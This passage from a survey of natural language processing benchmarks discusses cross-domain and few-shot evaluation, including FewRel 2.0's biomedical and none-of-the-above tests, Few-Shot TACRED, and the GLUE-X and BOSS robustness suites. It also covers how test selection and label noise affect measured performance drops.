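Gao and colleagues built the new test set much the same way as the old one. They matched sentences from PubMed, a database of biomedical literature, with facts from the Unified Medical Language System (UMLS), a biomedical knowledge base. At least two annotators checked each sentence, and a third settled disagreements. The set has 25 relations with 100 sentences each. One relation is *may treat*, as in "Ribavirin remains essential to Chronic Hepatitis C treatment", and another is *manifestation of*, which links a symptom to a disease.

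Models still train on the 64 Wikipedia relations. Gao and colleagues validated on SemEval-2010 Task 8, a relation dataset whose text and relations differ from those of both Wikipedia and PubMed. This setup is stricter than CrossNER's, which used labelled target-domain sentences for validation.

FewRel 1.0 already tested models on relations they hadn't seen in training, so unseen relations alone can't explain a lower score on the biomedical test. The added difficulty comes from the text and the kind of relation. Wikipedia relations such as *place of birth* mostly connect people, places and works, while the biomedical ones connect drugs, diseases and genes.

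Unfamiliar names may matter as much as unfamiliar sentences. Han, Gao and colleagues (2020), in *More Data, More Relations, More Context and More Openness*, tested how much relation classifiers learn from names and from the surrounding text. On Wiki80, a Wikipedia dataset, BERT had an accuracy of 86.1% with the full input, 73.4% with the two names hidden and 76.3% with the names alone. A model that recognises "Memphis, Tennessee" as a place can rule out most relations from the name alone, but it may not recognise thiabendazole as a drug.

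### Prototypical networks, BERT-PAIR and adversarial training

A prototypical network labels a new word by finding the nearest average vector, or prototype. For relation classification, the encoder $f$ turns a whole sentence with two marked names into a vector, and the prototype $z_r$ is the average for the $K$ support sentences of relation $r$. With $d$ for the distance between two vectors, the probability of each relation is

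$$p(r \mid x) = \frac{e^{-d(f(x),\,z_r)}}{\sum_{r'} e^{-d(f(x),\,z_{r'})}}.$$

Training on episodes drawn from the 64 training relations teaches the encoder to place sentences with the same relation near each other, which might also work for relations it has never seen. Gao and colleagues tried two encoders, BERT and a convolutional neural network (CNN), which is a simpler model that detects patterns in short runs of words.

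BERT-PAIR, which they introduced, doesn't compress each sentence into a vector before comparing it with others. BERT reads the query and one support sentence together and gives the pair two scores, $B_1$ for "same relation" and $B_0$ for "different relation". The score of relation $r$ is the average of $B_1$ over its support sentences $x_r^1, \dots, x_r^K$:

$$o_r = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} B_1(x, x_r^j).$$

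The model predicts the relation with the highest score. Reading the two sentences together lets BERT match a phrase in one with a phrase in the other, but it takes a lot of computation, because a single query in a 5-way 5-shot episode requires 25 comparisons.

Adversarial training is a way to adapt a model with unlabelled text from the target domain. A second network, the discriminator $D$, receives a sentence's vector and estimates the probability that the sentence came from Wikipedia. The encoder trains on the relation task and, at the same time, tries to make the discriminator fail:

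$$\min_{f}\max_{D}\; \sum_{x\in \text{Wikipedia}} \log D(f(x)) \;+\; \sum_{x\in \text{PubMed}} \log\big(1-D(f(x))\big).$$

If the domain can no longer be identified from the vectors, a rule that works for Wikipedia sentences is more likely to work for biomedical ones. Adversarial training is meant to reduce the divergence between domains in Ben-David and colleagues' bound. However, the bound assumes that both domains have the same labels, and in FewRel 2.0 they don't.

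### How far the scores fell

All the models lost a great deal of accuracy on the biomedical test. The table gives accuracy in percent on 5-way episodes, where guessing scores 20%:

| Model (2019) | 1-shot, Wikipedia | 1-shot, biomedical | 5-shot, Wikipedia | 5-shot, biomedical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph neural network | 66.23 | 27.94 | 81.28 | 29.33 |
| Prototypical network, CNN | 74.52 | 35.09 | 88.40 | 49.37 |
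| The same with adversarial training | 70.28 | 42.21 | 84.63 | 58.71 |
| Prototypical network, BERT | 80.68 | 40.12 | 89.60 | 51.50 |
| The same with adversarial training | 73.35 | 41.90 | 82.30 | 54.74 |
| BERT-PAIR | 88.32 | 56.25 | 93.22 | 67.44 |

BERT-PAIR did best on both tests, but its generalisation gap was 32 points with one example per relation and 26 with five. On Søgaard and colleagues' error reduction measure, where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect, its 1-shot score fell from 0.85 on Wikipedia to 0.45 on biomedical text. The graph neural network, which passes information between the support sentences and the query, did little better than guessing on biomedical text. Increasing the examples per relation from one to five raised its accuracy by 15 points on Wikipedia but only 1.4 points on biomedical text.

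Replacing the CNN in the prototypical network with BERT, a pretrained encoder, raised 1-shot accuracy by 6 points on Wikipedia and 5 points on the biomedical text. The gap between the two domains stayed at about 40 points.

Adversarial training raised the CNN network's biomedical scores by 7.1 points (1-shot) and 9.3 points (5-shot), and lowered its Wikipedia scores by about 4 points. With BERT, the 1-shot score rose by only 1.8 points on the biomedical test and fell by 7.3 on Wikipedia. The generalisation gap between the two tests shrank from 40.6 to 31.5 points, but four fifths of that reduction came from the lower Wikipedia score. A smaller gap is therefore a poor goal, because a model can reach it by losing accuracy in the source domain.

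Cong, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Inductive Unsupervised Domain Adaptation for Few-Shot Classification via Clustering*, suggest why adversarial training can do harm here. It is useful to align relations that have a close counterpart in the other domain, such as *classified as* in the biomedical data and *instance of* in Wikipedia. But some relations have no counterpart, and an encoder that has to make the two domains look alike overall pushes these towards unrelated Wikipedia relations.

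Gao and colleagues also measured how much a little biomedical training data would help. They moved ten relations, with 1,000 sentences, from the test set to the training set and retrained BERT-PAIR. It scored 72.30% in the 1-shot test and 80.50% in the 5-shot test, 16 and 13 points more than before. This is a large gain from adding about 2% to the training data, and the model still had to learn each test relation from one or five examples. But part of the gain may come from the change in the test. Only 15 relations remained in it, and if the ten removed were harder than average, the score would have risen without any extra training. Gao and colleagues don't report the original model's score on the same 15 relations, which would show how much the extra training helped.

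The FewRel 2.0 paper doesn't report a human score on the biomedical test. Miller and colleagues answered questions from their new domains themselves and found the text only slightly harder for people. Without a similar check, some of BERT-PAIR's 32-point gap could reflect relations that are harder for any reader to tell apart. Cong and colleagues found that five of the ten biomedical relations they examined failed to form separate clusters, even with their improved encoder. Two of these were *gene plays role in process* and *biological process involves gene product*, which seem to describe much the same fact with the gene and the process in reverse order.

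Random sampling of relations hides some of this confusion. If two near-identical relations are both among the 25, they appear together in only one 5-way episode in 30 ($\frac{5}{25}\times\frac{4}{24}=\frac{1}{30}$) and about one 10-way episode in seven. The FewRel team acknowledged the problem in Han and colleagues' 2020 review. Accuracy fell sharply when they picked five similar relations by hand instead of at random, and it also fell as the number of relations to choose from grew. They concluded that the standard protocol may overestimate progress, because models can rely on simple textual cues when the relations are very different.

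### Later scores on the biomedical test

Cong and colleagues developed DaFeC to make better use of unlabelled biomedical text. It groups 2,500 unlabelled PubMed sentences into clusters, treats each cluster as a relation, and trains on these invented labels together with the Wikipedia data. It still uses adversarial training, but reduces its weight as training proceeds, so that the encoder aligns similar relations first and isn't forced to align the rest. DaFeC raised BERT-PAIR's accuracy by 4.95 points to 61.20% in the 5-way 1-shot test and by 9.55 points to 76.99% in the 5-shot test. Most of the gain seems to come from the clusters, since leaving them out in a separate comparison lowered the 5-shot score from 76.83% to 68.47%, close to BERT-PAIR's original result.

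By August 2020, the leaderboard for the biomedical test had much higher scores. THUNLP lists these entries among others:

| Entry | 5 relations, 1 example each | 5 relations, 5 examples each | 10 relations, 1 example each | 10 relations, 5 examples each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DualGraph (August 2020) | 80.11 | 91.01 | 73.89 | 82.34 |
| GTP (August 2020) | 80.04 | 92.58 | 69.25 | 86.88 |
| PAMN (June 2020) | 77.54 | 90.40 | 65.98 | 82.03 |
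| BERT-PAIR (November 2019) | 67.41 | 78.57 | 54.89 | 66.85 |

With five examples per relation, GTP came within a point of the 93.22% that BERT-PAIR scored on Wikipedia. The steep fall that Gao and colleagues reported therefore reflected the models of 2019, not a limit on what a trained model could do. It is less clear how the three best entries closed the gap, because they are all anonymous. If one used an encoder pretrained on biomedical papers, for example, the text and names would not be new to it, and its score would be weaker evidence of transfer from Wikipedia.

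BERT-PAIR's leaderboard score, 67.41%, is also 11 points higher than its score in the paper. The adversarial CNN has the same scores in both places, so a new version of BERT-PAIR seems a likelier explanation than a new test set, unless THUNLP copied the older figures. Either way, 67.41% is the better baseline for the other entries. The 16-point gain from 1,000 biomedical sentences is also somewhat doubtful, since the resulting 72.30% is only five points above BERT-PAIR's leaderboard score.

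Several entries appear on the leaderboards for both domains. In the 5-way 1-shot test on Wikipedia, PAMN scores 90.10% and an entry named Anonymous Groundhog scores 90.31%. On the biomedical test, PAMN scores 77.54% and Anonymous Groundhog scores 67.23%. If each name refers to the same system on both leaderboards, the Wikipedia scores did not predict the ten-point gap on biomedical text.

### None of the above

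In all the tests so far, one of the offered relations is always correct. But when someone searches medical papers for treatments, most sentences express some other relation or none. Gao and colleagues' second addition was therefore a none-of-the-above (NOTA) test. A fraction $\alpha$ of the queries, called the NOTA rate, comes from test relations outside the $N$ offered, and the correct answer to these is NOTA.

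If a model answers a share $a$ of the ordinary queries correctly and a share $n$ of the NOTA queries, its accuracy is

$$\text{accuracy} = (1-\alpha)\,a + \alpha\,n.$$

A model that ignores the NOTA option always picks one of the $N$ relations, so $n = 0$ and its accuracy is $(1-\alpha)$ times its usual score. For BERT-PAIR at a 50% rate, this gives $0.5 \times 88.32 = 44.16\%$, and Gao and colleagues report 43.99%. At nominal rates of 15% and 30%, the formula gives 75.07% and 61.82%, but the reported scores are 73.60% and 63.00%. The reported scores closely fit actual rates of one in six and two in seven, which suggests that the episodes had one or two NOTA queries for every five ordinary ones.

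Prototypical networks work badly with the obvious remedy of adding NOTA as an extra relation, with support sentences drawn from relations outside the $N$. These sentences have nothing in common except that they don't belong to the $N$ relations, so their average is not close to anything in particular.

BERT-PAIR instead calculates a NOTA score from the comparisons it has already made:

$$o_{\text{NOTA}} = \min_{r}\; \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} B_0(x, x_r^j).$$

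For each relation, the formula averages the "different relation" scores, and the lowest average becomes the NOTA score. The model can therefore choose NOTA only if the query looks different from every candidate relation, since a strong resemblance to just one lowers the score.

Gao and colleagues trained the models with a NOTA rate of 50% and tested them at four rates. These are the accuracies on 5-way 1-shot episodes:

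| Model | 0% | 15% | 30% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-PAIR, ignoring NOTA | 88.32 | 73.60 | 63.00 | 43.99 |
| BERT-PAIR | 76.73 | 77.67 | 78.49 | 80.31 |
| Prototypical network (BERT), NOTA as an extra relation | 81.65 | 70.02 | 61.08 | 45.94 |

BERT-PAIR's average accuracy rises with the share of none-of-the-above (NOTA) queries only because it scores higher on them than on ordinary queries. Its accuracy on ordinary queries is 76.73%, while solving the formula for $n$ at the 50% rate gives about 84% on NOTA queries. When every query has an answer, BERT-PAIR scores 11.6 points lower with the "none" option than without it.

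By the same calculation, the prototypical network recognised only about 10% of the NOTA queries. A program that answered "none of the above" to everything would have scored 50% at the highest NOTA rate, four points more than the network. With five support sentences per relation, the network's score at that rate rose to 75.21%.

Gao and colleagues ran the NOTA test on the original Wikipedia relations to keep the two difficulties separate. This makes each result easier to interpret, but they never tested a model on biomedical queries that might match none of the given relations, which is what a user moving to a new field would face.

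### Few-Shot TACRED

Sabo, Elazar and colleagues (2021) argue in *Revisiting Few-shot Relation Classification* that FewRel 2.0 is far too easy, even with none-of-the-above (NOTA) queries. Each relation has the same number of examples, whereas in real text some relations are much rarer than others. At most half the queries are NOTA, and all of those express a clear relation from the same small set. In ordinary text, a pair of names often has no relation. For example, a sentence that begins "Wired reports" may say that Satya Nadella works for Microsoft without expressing any relation between Nadella and Wired. The entities in FewRel are also mostly proper names, while real sentences often refer to people as "she" or "the director".

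Their alternative starts from TACRED, a dataset of news text that people labelled with 41 relations and a "no relation" category. They assigned 25 relations to training, 6 to development and 10 to testing, and kept TACRED's own division of the sentences. Within each part, they relabelled any relation assigned to another part as NOTA, much as Few-NERD labels names of other types as O. They draw each episode's support set in the usual way, but the query can be any remaining example in that part.

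This change makes NOTA by far the most common correct answer. Only 5.2% of the test examples express one of the ten test relations, and a 5-way episode includes only half of those relations, so NOTA is correct for about 97.5% of queries. Accuracy is then useless as a metric, because answering NOTA every time would score about 97.5%. Sabo and colleagues instead use micro-F1 over the relations, which gives no credit for correct NOTA answers.

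They also proposed a different way to recognise NOTA. A common method sets one similarity threshold and predicts "none" if the query falls below it for every relation. This works only if sentences vary by about the same amount within each relation, and those for *educated at* may vary more than those for *date of birth*. Their model, MNAV, learns up to 20 vectors that stand for NOTA and predicts "none" if one of these is closer to the query than any relation's prototype. The cut-off can therefore vary across the vector space.

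| Model (micro-F1) | FewRel 2.0, 1-shot | FewRel 2.0, 5-shot | Few-Shot TACRED, 1-shot | Few-Shot TACRED, 5-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single threshold | 73.34 | 78.89 | 6.87 | 13.57 |
| BERT-PAIR | 71.85 | 75.43 | 10.19 | not run |
| MNAV | 75.22 | 80.06 | 12.39 | 30.04 |

The FewRel 2.0 columns cover the development relations at a NOTA rate of 50%. On the official test set at that rate, MNAV's accuracy was 81.69% with one example and 87.74% with five, slightly better than BERT-PAIR's 80.31% and 86.06%. The 5-shot version of BERT-PAIR on TACRED needed more memory than the researchers' hardware had.

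Much of the fall follows from the NOTA rate alone. Suppose a model finds the right relation for 60% of the queries that have one, answers "none" for the other 40%, and wrongly assigns a relation to 5% of the NOTA queries. Out of 1,000 queries at a 50% NOTA rate, it gives 300 correct relations and 25 false alarms, and its F1 is 73. At 97.5%, it gives 15 correct relations and 49 false alarms, and its F1 is 34. The model is equally good in both cases, but at the higher rate false alarms outnumber its correct relations by more than three to one. A user searching real text would also see mostly false alarms, which is a good argument for testing at a realistic rate. But because F1 depends on the rate, scores at different rates can't be compared as measures of how well a model generalises.

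When Sabo and colleagues raised the share of none-of-the-above queries in FewRel 2.0 to 97.5%, the gap between MNAV's scores on FewRel 2.0 and Few-Shot TACRED narrowed from 63 points to 30 in the 1-shot test and from 50 to 15 in the 5-shot test. Reducing the FewRel training data to the size of TACRED's lowered the score by only 5 points in the 1-shot test and 1.5 in the 5-shot test. Including pronouns and common nouns alongside proper names had an inconsistent effect. It lowered F1 from 33.5 to 18.7 with five examples but raised it with one.

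They also trained MNAV on many examples of the test relations, a comparison that CrossNER lacks, and gave it the same 5-way 5-shot test. It scored 61.19, about twice the 30.04 it scored when those relations were new. Both versions were trained and tested on news text, so the 31-point difference comes from the relations being new, not from a change of domain.

### Entity types as a shortcut

MNAV's mistakes suggest that it had learned to rely on entity types. Sabo and colleagues read 50 cases where it chose a wrong relation, and in every one the query and the chosen example had the same two types of entity, in the same order. For example, a person and a place might be linked by *city of death* in one sentence and *state of residence* in the other. Types are useful evidence, but they can't distinguish between relations that hold between the same types. The model also found the right relation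 less often when the two entities appeared in the opposite order from the support sentence (11% of cases) than when the order matched (16%).

Alam, Islam and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Realistic Few-Shot Relation Extraction*, tested how well entity types alone predict the relation. Their baseline ignores the words of the sentence. It picks a random support sentence with the same entity types as the query and copies its relation, or answers "none" if there isn't one. On 5-way 1-shot Few-Shot TACRED, its F1 was 10.73. It found 91% of the true relations, but only 6% of the relations it reported were correct. MNAV did barely better in the same study, with an F1 of 10.85. With five examples per relation, MNAV scored much higher than the baseline, at 27.73 against 10.67.

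The best system in that comparison scored 24.78 and 34.59. It generates rules from the grammatical path between the two entities, and when no rule matches a sentence exactly, a neural network estimates how close the match is. Other systems scored highest on the other two datasets, which Alam and colleagues built by the same procedure from *New York Times* and Wikipedia text. The top scores were 29.00 and 22.26 on the *Times* dataset and 9.74 and 19.83 on the Wikipedia one.

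Labelling errors probably explain some of those low scores. Both datasets rely on distant supervision without the human check that FewRel had. If the knowledge base lacks a fact, a sentence that states it can be labelled NOTA, and a model that recognises the relation is marked wrong. These errors matter a great deal at a realistic NOTA rate, because even a small share of mislabelled NOTA queries can outnumber the queries labelled with a relation.

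## How are cross-domain test suites assembled from existing datasets?

Labelling new text by hand, as was done for CrossRE and FewRel 2.0, is slow and expensive. A cheaper method is to find two datasets that already have the same kind of labels, train a model on one and test it on the other. For example, researchers can train a sentiment classifier on film reviews and test it on product reviews, because both come with star ratings. Several groups have combined such pairs into suites that cover many tasks. The performance drops they report vary greatly, largely because they chose their test sets in different ways.

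### Splits and pairs

Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, built a suite from seven English datasets. They split some datasets by metadata, such as the cuisine of the restaurant in a Yelp review. They also paired two film review datasets, IMDb, which has long reviews by ordinary viewers, and SST-2, which has short ones by critics. They trained models on each dataset and tested them on the other, using no data from the target domain for training.

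The study covered 13 models, including BERT, RoBERTa and several older networks that were not pretrained on whole sentences. One of these was an LSTM, which reads a text word by word. The table gives the average change in score, in points, when the test moved to a different source. The averages are calculated from the results for individual pairs, since the paper gives no overall figure:

| Dataset and task | What differs between training and test | LSTM | BERT Base | RoBERTa |
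|---|---|---|---|---|
| STS-B, how similar two sentences are | Headlines or news paraphrases; image or video captions | −45.6 | −8.0 | −5.8 |
| SST-2 and IMDb, sentiment | Critics or ordinary viewers | −17.9 | −4.4 | −3.1 |
| ReCoRD, reading comprehension | CNN or *Daily Mail* | not run | −1.5 | +0.4 |
| Yelp, sentiment | Cuisine of the restaurant | −0.8 | −0.8 | −0.9 |
| MNLI, inference | Telephone calls, then letters or face-to-face talk | not reported | +0.1 | +0.1 |

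The seventh dataset, Amazon reviews, gave mixed results. BERT transferred well between men's, women's and baby clothing but badly from baby clothing to music.

Pretraining helped most on the hardest pairs. Between headlines and news paraphrases, the LSTM lost 68 points, BERT 17 and RoBERTa 16. On Yelp, however, the LSTM lost no more than BERT. Diners probably use much the same words to praise and criticise American and Japanese restaurants, so a model that generalises better has little advantage on this split.

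The ReCoRD average combines two opposite results. BERT's score fell 6.6 points when it was trained on CNN articles and tested on *Daily Mail* articles, and rose 3.6 points in the other direction. Hendrycks and colleagues take this as a sign that the two test sets differ in difficulty. Testing in only one direction would have shown either a clear gap or none.

### GLUE-X

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *GLUE-X*, applied the same idea to GLUE, a popular collection of English tasks with a public leaderboard. Models train on the original GLUE data, and the test examples come from other datasets with matching labels. The last two columns compare ELECTRA-large, the best model in the study, with human annotators on the new test sets:

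| Training set and task | Test sets | ELECTRA-large | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, sentiment | IMDb, Yelp, Amazon, Flipkart | 94.67 | 92.36 |
| MNLI, inference | MNLI's "mismatched" genres, SNLI, SICK | 76.94 | 84.13 |
| QNLI, whether a sentence answers a question | NewsQA | 80.44 | 81.10 |
| RTE, entailment | SciTail, HANS | 78.74 | 86.53 |
| MRPC, paraphrase | QQP, Twitter | 69.96 | 79.31 |
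| QQP, paraphrase | MRPC, Twitter | 77.24 | 78.46 |
| STS-B, sentence similarity | SICK | 81.14 | 80.28 |
| CoLA, whether a sentence is grammatical | Grammar Test | 37.85 | 58.98 |

Yang and colleagues fine-tuned 19 pretrained models and found that scores fell by an average of 20.05% of their original value. ELECTRA-large fell from 89.18 to 74.62, a drop of 14.6 points, or 16.3%. The average drop across all 19 models was 16.8 points.

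The human annotators saw instructions and a few examples from the training domain, then labelled 1,000 examples from each test set. They averaged 80.14, about 7 points below the human score on the original tasks. The models' scores therefore probably drop partly because the test sets are harder or follow different labelling rules.

Leaving out CoLA reduces people's lead over ELECTRA-large from 5.5 points to 3.3. CoLA is scored with a correlation that is 0 for guessing and 100 for perfect answers, and both people and models did poorly on its new test set.

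The test sets also vary widely in how they differ from their training sets. HANS contains artificial sentences, while all four sentiment sets contain reviews, much like SST-2. ELECTRA-large scored higher than the annotators on those reviews, which might suggest that sentiment analysis transfers easily.

### The BOSS protocol

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP*, argue that such tests are too easy, and they criticise GLUE-X for choosing datasets mainly by popularity. Their alternative is BOSS, a suite of five tasks, each with one training set and three test sets. *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, still presents it as a notable attempt at a more challenging suite. Yuan and colleagues chose the datasets by a fixed procedure:

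1. Collect existing datasets for the task and convert them to a common set of labels.
2. Choose a large and varied dataset for training.
3. Allow at most one test set from each text source, and none from the source of the training set.
4. Prefer test sets whose text is semantically unlike the training text.
5. Train a model, test it on the remaining candidates and keep the ones that cause the largest drops.

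The fourth step uses SimCSE, a model that turns a text into a vector and gives texts with similar meanings similar vectors. Averaging the vectors of all the examples in a dataset $A$ gives a centre $\bar{v}_A$. The similarity of two datasets is the cosine of the angle between their centres, multiplied by 100:

$$\text{sim}(A,B) = 100 \times \frac{\bar{v}_A \cdot \bar{v}_B}{\lVert \bar{v}_A\rVert\,\lVert \bar{v}_B\rVert}.$$

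For sentiment analysis, the researchers chose Amazon reviews as the training set because they cover many kinds of product. They kept reviews with one, three or five stars, labelled them negative, neutral and positive, and balanced the three classes. The classifier was a fine-tuned T5, a pretrained model that writes its answers as text. These are its scores in the paper's first version, of June 2023:

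| Test set | Text | Accuracy (%) | Included in BOSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Product reviews | 90.94 | as the training source |
| IMDb | Film reviews | 92.69 | no |
| SST | Short film reviews | 75.16 | yes |
| SemEval | Tweets | 49.90 | yes |
| DynaSent | Sentences collected to mislead sentiment models | 47.38 | yes |

Testing this classifier only on IMDb would show no gap, since it did slightly better there than on Amazon, while testing it only on DynaSent would show a gap of 44 points. IMDb and SST both contain film reviews, so the protocol allows only one of them, and SST is preferred because the drop there is larger.

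The labels may explain some of this contrast. IMDb has no neutral reviews, so the classifier never has to recognise one. In the Amazon data, "neutral" means a three-star review, which often mixes praise and criticism, whereas a neutral tweet may express no opinion.

The complete suite, with accuracy for the first three tasks and F1 for the last two, looks like this:

| Task | Training set and in-domain score | Test sets and scores | Average drop |
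|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment analysis | Amazon, 90.94 | SST 75.16, SemEval 49.90, DynaSent 47.38 | 33.5 |
| Toxicity detection | Civil Comments, 87.15 | ToxiGen 68.83, Implicit Hate 63.77, AdvCivil 57.47 | 23.8 |
| Natural language inference | MNLI, 89.40 | WANLI 63.32, ContractNLI 37.06, ANLI 36.19 | 43.9 |
| Named entity recognition | Few-NERD, 79.89 | CoNLL 69.10, E-NER 48.01, WNUT 45.45 | 25.7 |
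| Question answering | SQuAD, 93.14 | NewsQA 63.77, AdvQA 51.19, SearchQA 37.47 | 42.3 |

The NER scores come from DeBERTa, a relative of BERT, and the others from T5. The paper is inconsistent about whether these were the base or the large versions. The average drop over the five tasks is about 34 points, twice the figure for GLUE-X and far more than BERT's drop on most of the pairs in the 2020 suite.

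### How selection affects the drop

The protocol's last step guarantees large drops, so their size says little about how models do on new domains in general. The candidates that Yuan and colleagues rejected show how much the selection matters. The same models lost the following numbers of points on them:

| Task | Average drop on sets in BOSS | Rejected candidates | Average drop on rejected candidates |
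|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity detection | 23.8 | AbuseAnalyzer, Hate Speech, HSOL, OLID | 8.2 |
| Natural language inference | 43.9 | BioNLI, CB, DocNLI, SNLI | 13.4 |
| Named entity recognition | 25.7 | CrossNER | 13.3 |
| Question answering | 42.3 | HotpotQA, Natural Questions, SQuAD Shifts, TriviaQA | 17.9 |

Accuracy drops two to three times as much on the chosen sets as on the rejected ones. The comparison is rough, because the researchers rejected some candidates for other reasons, and BioNLI and DocNLI have only two labels instead of three. Still, the models also lost accuracy on the rejected sets, so selection doesn't explain the whole gap.

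The datasets that Yuan and colleagues rejected include SQuAD Shifts, a collection by Miller and colleagues that differs from SQuAD in little besides the source of its text. T5 scored 89.02 on it, only 4 points below its SQuAD score, and Yuan and colleagues left it out as the least challenging candidate. Their protocol therefore excluded the best-controlled comparison available and kept SearchQA, whose passages are more than five times as long as SQuAD's.

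The reasons for rejecting CrossNER are also less clear than they seem. It comes from Wikipedia, like Few-NERD, so the one-source rule excludes it. Yuan and colleagues add that the model's performance supports this decision, but its score fell by 13.3 points on CrossNER and by only 10.8 on CoNLL, which they kept. For this comparison they had merged all the labels into CoNLL's four types, so CrossNER's enzymes and elections both became "miscellaneous". This removed most of the difficulty its specialised types were meant to add.

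Semantic similarity was a poor guide to difficulty. In question answering, SQuAD Shifts was the candidate least similar to SQuAD (42.8) but caused the smallest performance drop, while AdvQA was the most similar (96.3) and caused a drop of 42 points. An average vector mostly reflects a dataset's topic and can miss differences in question phrasing or in how much reasoning the answers need.

The researchers didn't apply a fixed similarity threshold. They excluded SNLI partly for its similarity to MNLI (47.4), but kept AdvQA, WANLI (85.2) and AdvCivil (95.2). They explain that these three datasets derive from the corresponding training sets, so some similarity is expected. That is true, but it also makes them doubtful examples of a new domain.

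### Adversarial sets are not domains

Four of BOSS's 15 test sets are adversarial: DynaSent, AdvCivil, ANLI and AdvQA. Yuan and colleagues wanted an adversarial set for each language-understanding task, and they built AdvCivil because toxicity detection lacked one. They added typos and distracting sentences to Civil Comments, and three annotators removed examples whose meaning or label had changed. AdvQA consists of questions that people wrote about SQuAD passages to fool models. Its passages come from Wikipedia, like the training data, so a low score shows that the model struggles with harder questions but doesn't measure how well it handles text from other sources.

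Li and colleagues treat adversarial robustness and domain generalisation as separate lines of research. Combining the two in one suite makes the overall result hard to interpret. Hendrycks and colleagues left adversarial examples out of their suite because they considered such examples often unrelated to performance in real use.

The adversarial sets explain only part of the large drops in BOSS. Scores fell by an average of 42 points on those sets and 31 points on the other 11. Tweets, contracts and legal filings, which people wrote without language models in mind, each caused a drop of more than 30 points.

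How much these differences in accuracy matter to a user depends on how often each kind of text occurs. If a share $w_d$ of the texts comes from domain $d$, and the model's accuracy there is $a_d$, its overall accuracy is $\sum_d w_d a_d$. If a company's texts were 80% film reviews like IMDb's and 20% tweets like SemEval's, the Amazon classifier would label about 84% of them correctly. Its unweighted average on the three sentiment sets in BOSS is 57%. Neither BOSS nor the other two suites estimates these shares, which would differ for every user.

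### Should a test target what current models get wrong?

In *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, Bowman and Dahl (2021) object to out-of-distribution tests designed to make current models fail. They agree that standard benchmarks have serious faults, but they think researchers should repair them and keep drawing training and test data from the same distribution. They argue that low scores are easy to produce, since any model that makes mistakes would fail a test made entirely of its own errors.

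Bowman and Dahl mainly criticise adversarial filtering, which keeps only the examples that some existing model gets wrong. Suppose two models each answer 900 of 1,000 questions correctly but have no errors in common. On a benchmark made from the first model's 100 errors, that model scores 0% and the second scores 100%, although they are equally accurate on the full set. Bowman and Dahl warn that this rewards models for being "different without being better". Filtering also removes questions that test skills the existing model has mastered, so a new model could lose those skills without scoring lower.

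This criticism applies only partly to BOSS. ANLI consists of examples that people wrote to defeat particular models. But the BOSS protocol selects whole datasets, including the examples that T5 got right, so a new model can't score well just by making different mistakes.

Linzen (2020), who helped create HANS, argued in *How Can We Accelerate Progress Towards Human-like Linguistic Generalization?* for moving away from tests that share the training distribution, because they reward models for learning shortcuts. He holds models to the standard of human learners, who generalise consistently to rare sentence structures after hearing fewer than 100 million words before adulthood, whereas T5 was trained on about 130 billion.

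Linzen proposes "normative evaluation", in which experts write controlled examples of how a system ought to perform the task. Models would learn the task from a separate dataset and never train on the benchmark. He distinguishes this from an adversarial attack, which starts from one trained model and searches for changes that make it fail. A normative test defines correct behaviour without reference to any model, so it remains fair for later models.

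The two papers disagree more about who should write the examples than about adversarial tests. Bowman and Dahl accept expert-written tests for diagnosing particular faults, but they think experts concentrate on phenomena they already study and so cover a whole task poorly. They prefer crowdworkers with some expert help, careful checking and much larger test sets. They estimate that 500,000 inference examples with ten labels each would cost over $1 million. Their approach would give a better estimate of performance within a domain, but the three suites test performance outside it.

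The best defence of difficult test sets is that a benchmark needs room for improvement. Bowman and Dahl make this point themselves when they ask for benchmarks that are harder, larger or both, and Yuan and colleagues cite them in support of choosing challenging datasets. An improvement from 80% to 81% removes a twentieth of a model's errors, as does one from 98% to 98.1%. The number of examples needed to detect a difference $\delta$ at accuracy $p$ grows roughly as $p(1-p)/\delta^2$, so the second improvement takes about 12 times as many. (Bowman and Dahl put it at two orders of magnitude, which seems to ignore that scores near 100% vary less.)

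In BOSS, two models with similar in-domain scores can differ much more on other datasets. When Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned a three-billion-parameter T5 on MNLI, it scored 90.64 in-domain, against 89.40 for the smaller model. On ANLI, it scored 45.97 against 36.19. The gain on ANLI might only mean that the larger model makes different mistakes from the models that ANLI's examples were written to fool, but that wouldn't explain why accuracy also rose from 37.06 to 44.57 on ContractNLI, which consists of ordinary legal contracts.

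Yuan and colleagues also used BOSS to test five training methods meant to make models more robust. The most effective, FreeLB, adds small disturbances to the word vectors during training. It raised the score on nine of the 15 test sets and lowered it on six, for an average gain of 0.9 points. That left nearly all of the 34-point gap on BOSS in place, but a gain that small might have looked like real progress on SQuAD Shifts, where T5 had only 4 points to recover.

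## How much of a drop is a failure to generalise?

The gap that remained on BOSS may mean that the models transfer badly, but perhaps no training method could have closed most of it. A score can fall in a new domain because the model learned something that doesn't carry over, but also because the new text is harder to label, more of the test labels are wrong, or the annotators followed a different rule.

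Wrong labels alone can produce a sizeable gap. Take a classifier with two labels that finds the true answer for a share $a$ of the examples in any domain, and a test set in which a share $e$ of the labels is wrong. If the classifier's errors and the annotators' errors are unrelated, its measured accuracy is

$$a(1-e) + (1-a)e.$$

With $a = 0.9$, the classifier scores 88.4% on a test set with 2% wrong labels and 82% on one with 10%. The gap is 6.4 points, although the classifier is equally good in both domains.

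### Source drop and target drop

Calderon, Oved and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts*, call the generalisation gap the source drop. They argue that researchers should also measure the target drop, which is the shortfall against a model trained on the target domain. Let $s(A \to B)$ be the score on domain $B$ of a model trained on domain $A$. For a source domain $S$ and a target domain $T$,

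$$\text{SD} = s(S \to S) - s(S \to T), \qquad \text{TD} = s(T \to T) - s(S \to T).$$

Subtracting the target drop from the source drop cancels the cross-domain score:

$$\text{SD} - \text{TD} = s(S \to S) - s(T \to T).$$

The difference between the two in-domain scores is a rough measure of how much harder the target domain is for this kind of model.

The following scores are invented. They belong to two sentiment classifiers of the same design, with equal amounts of training data:

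| Trained on | Score on film reviews | Score on tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 92 | 74 |
| Tweets | 74 | 75 |

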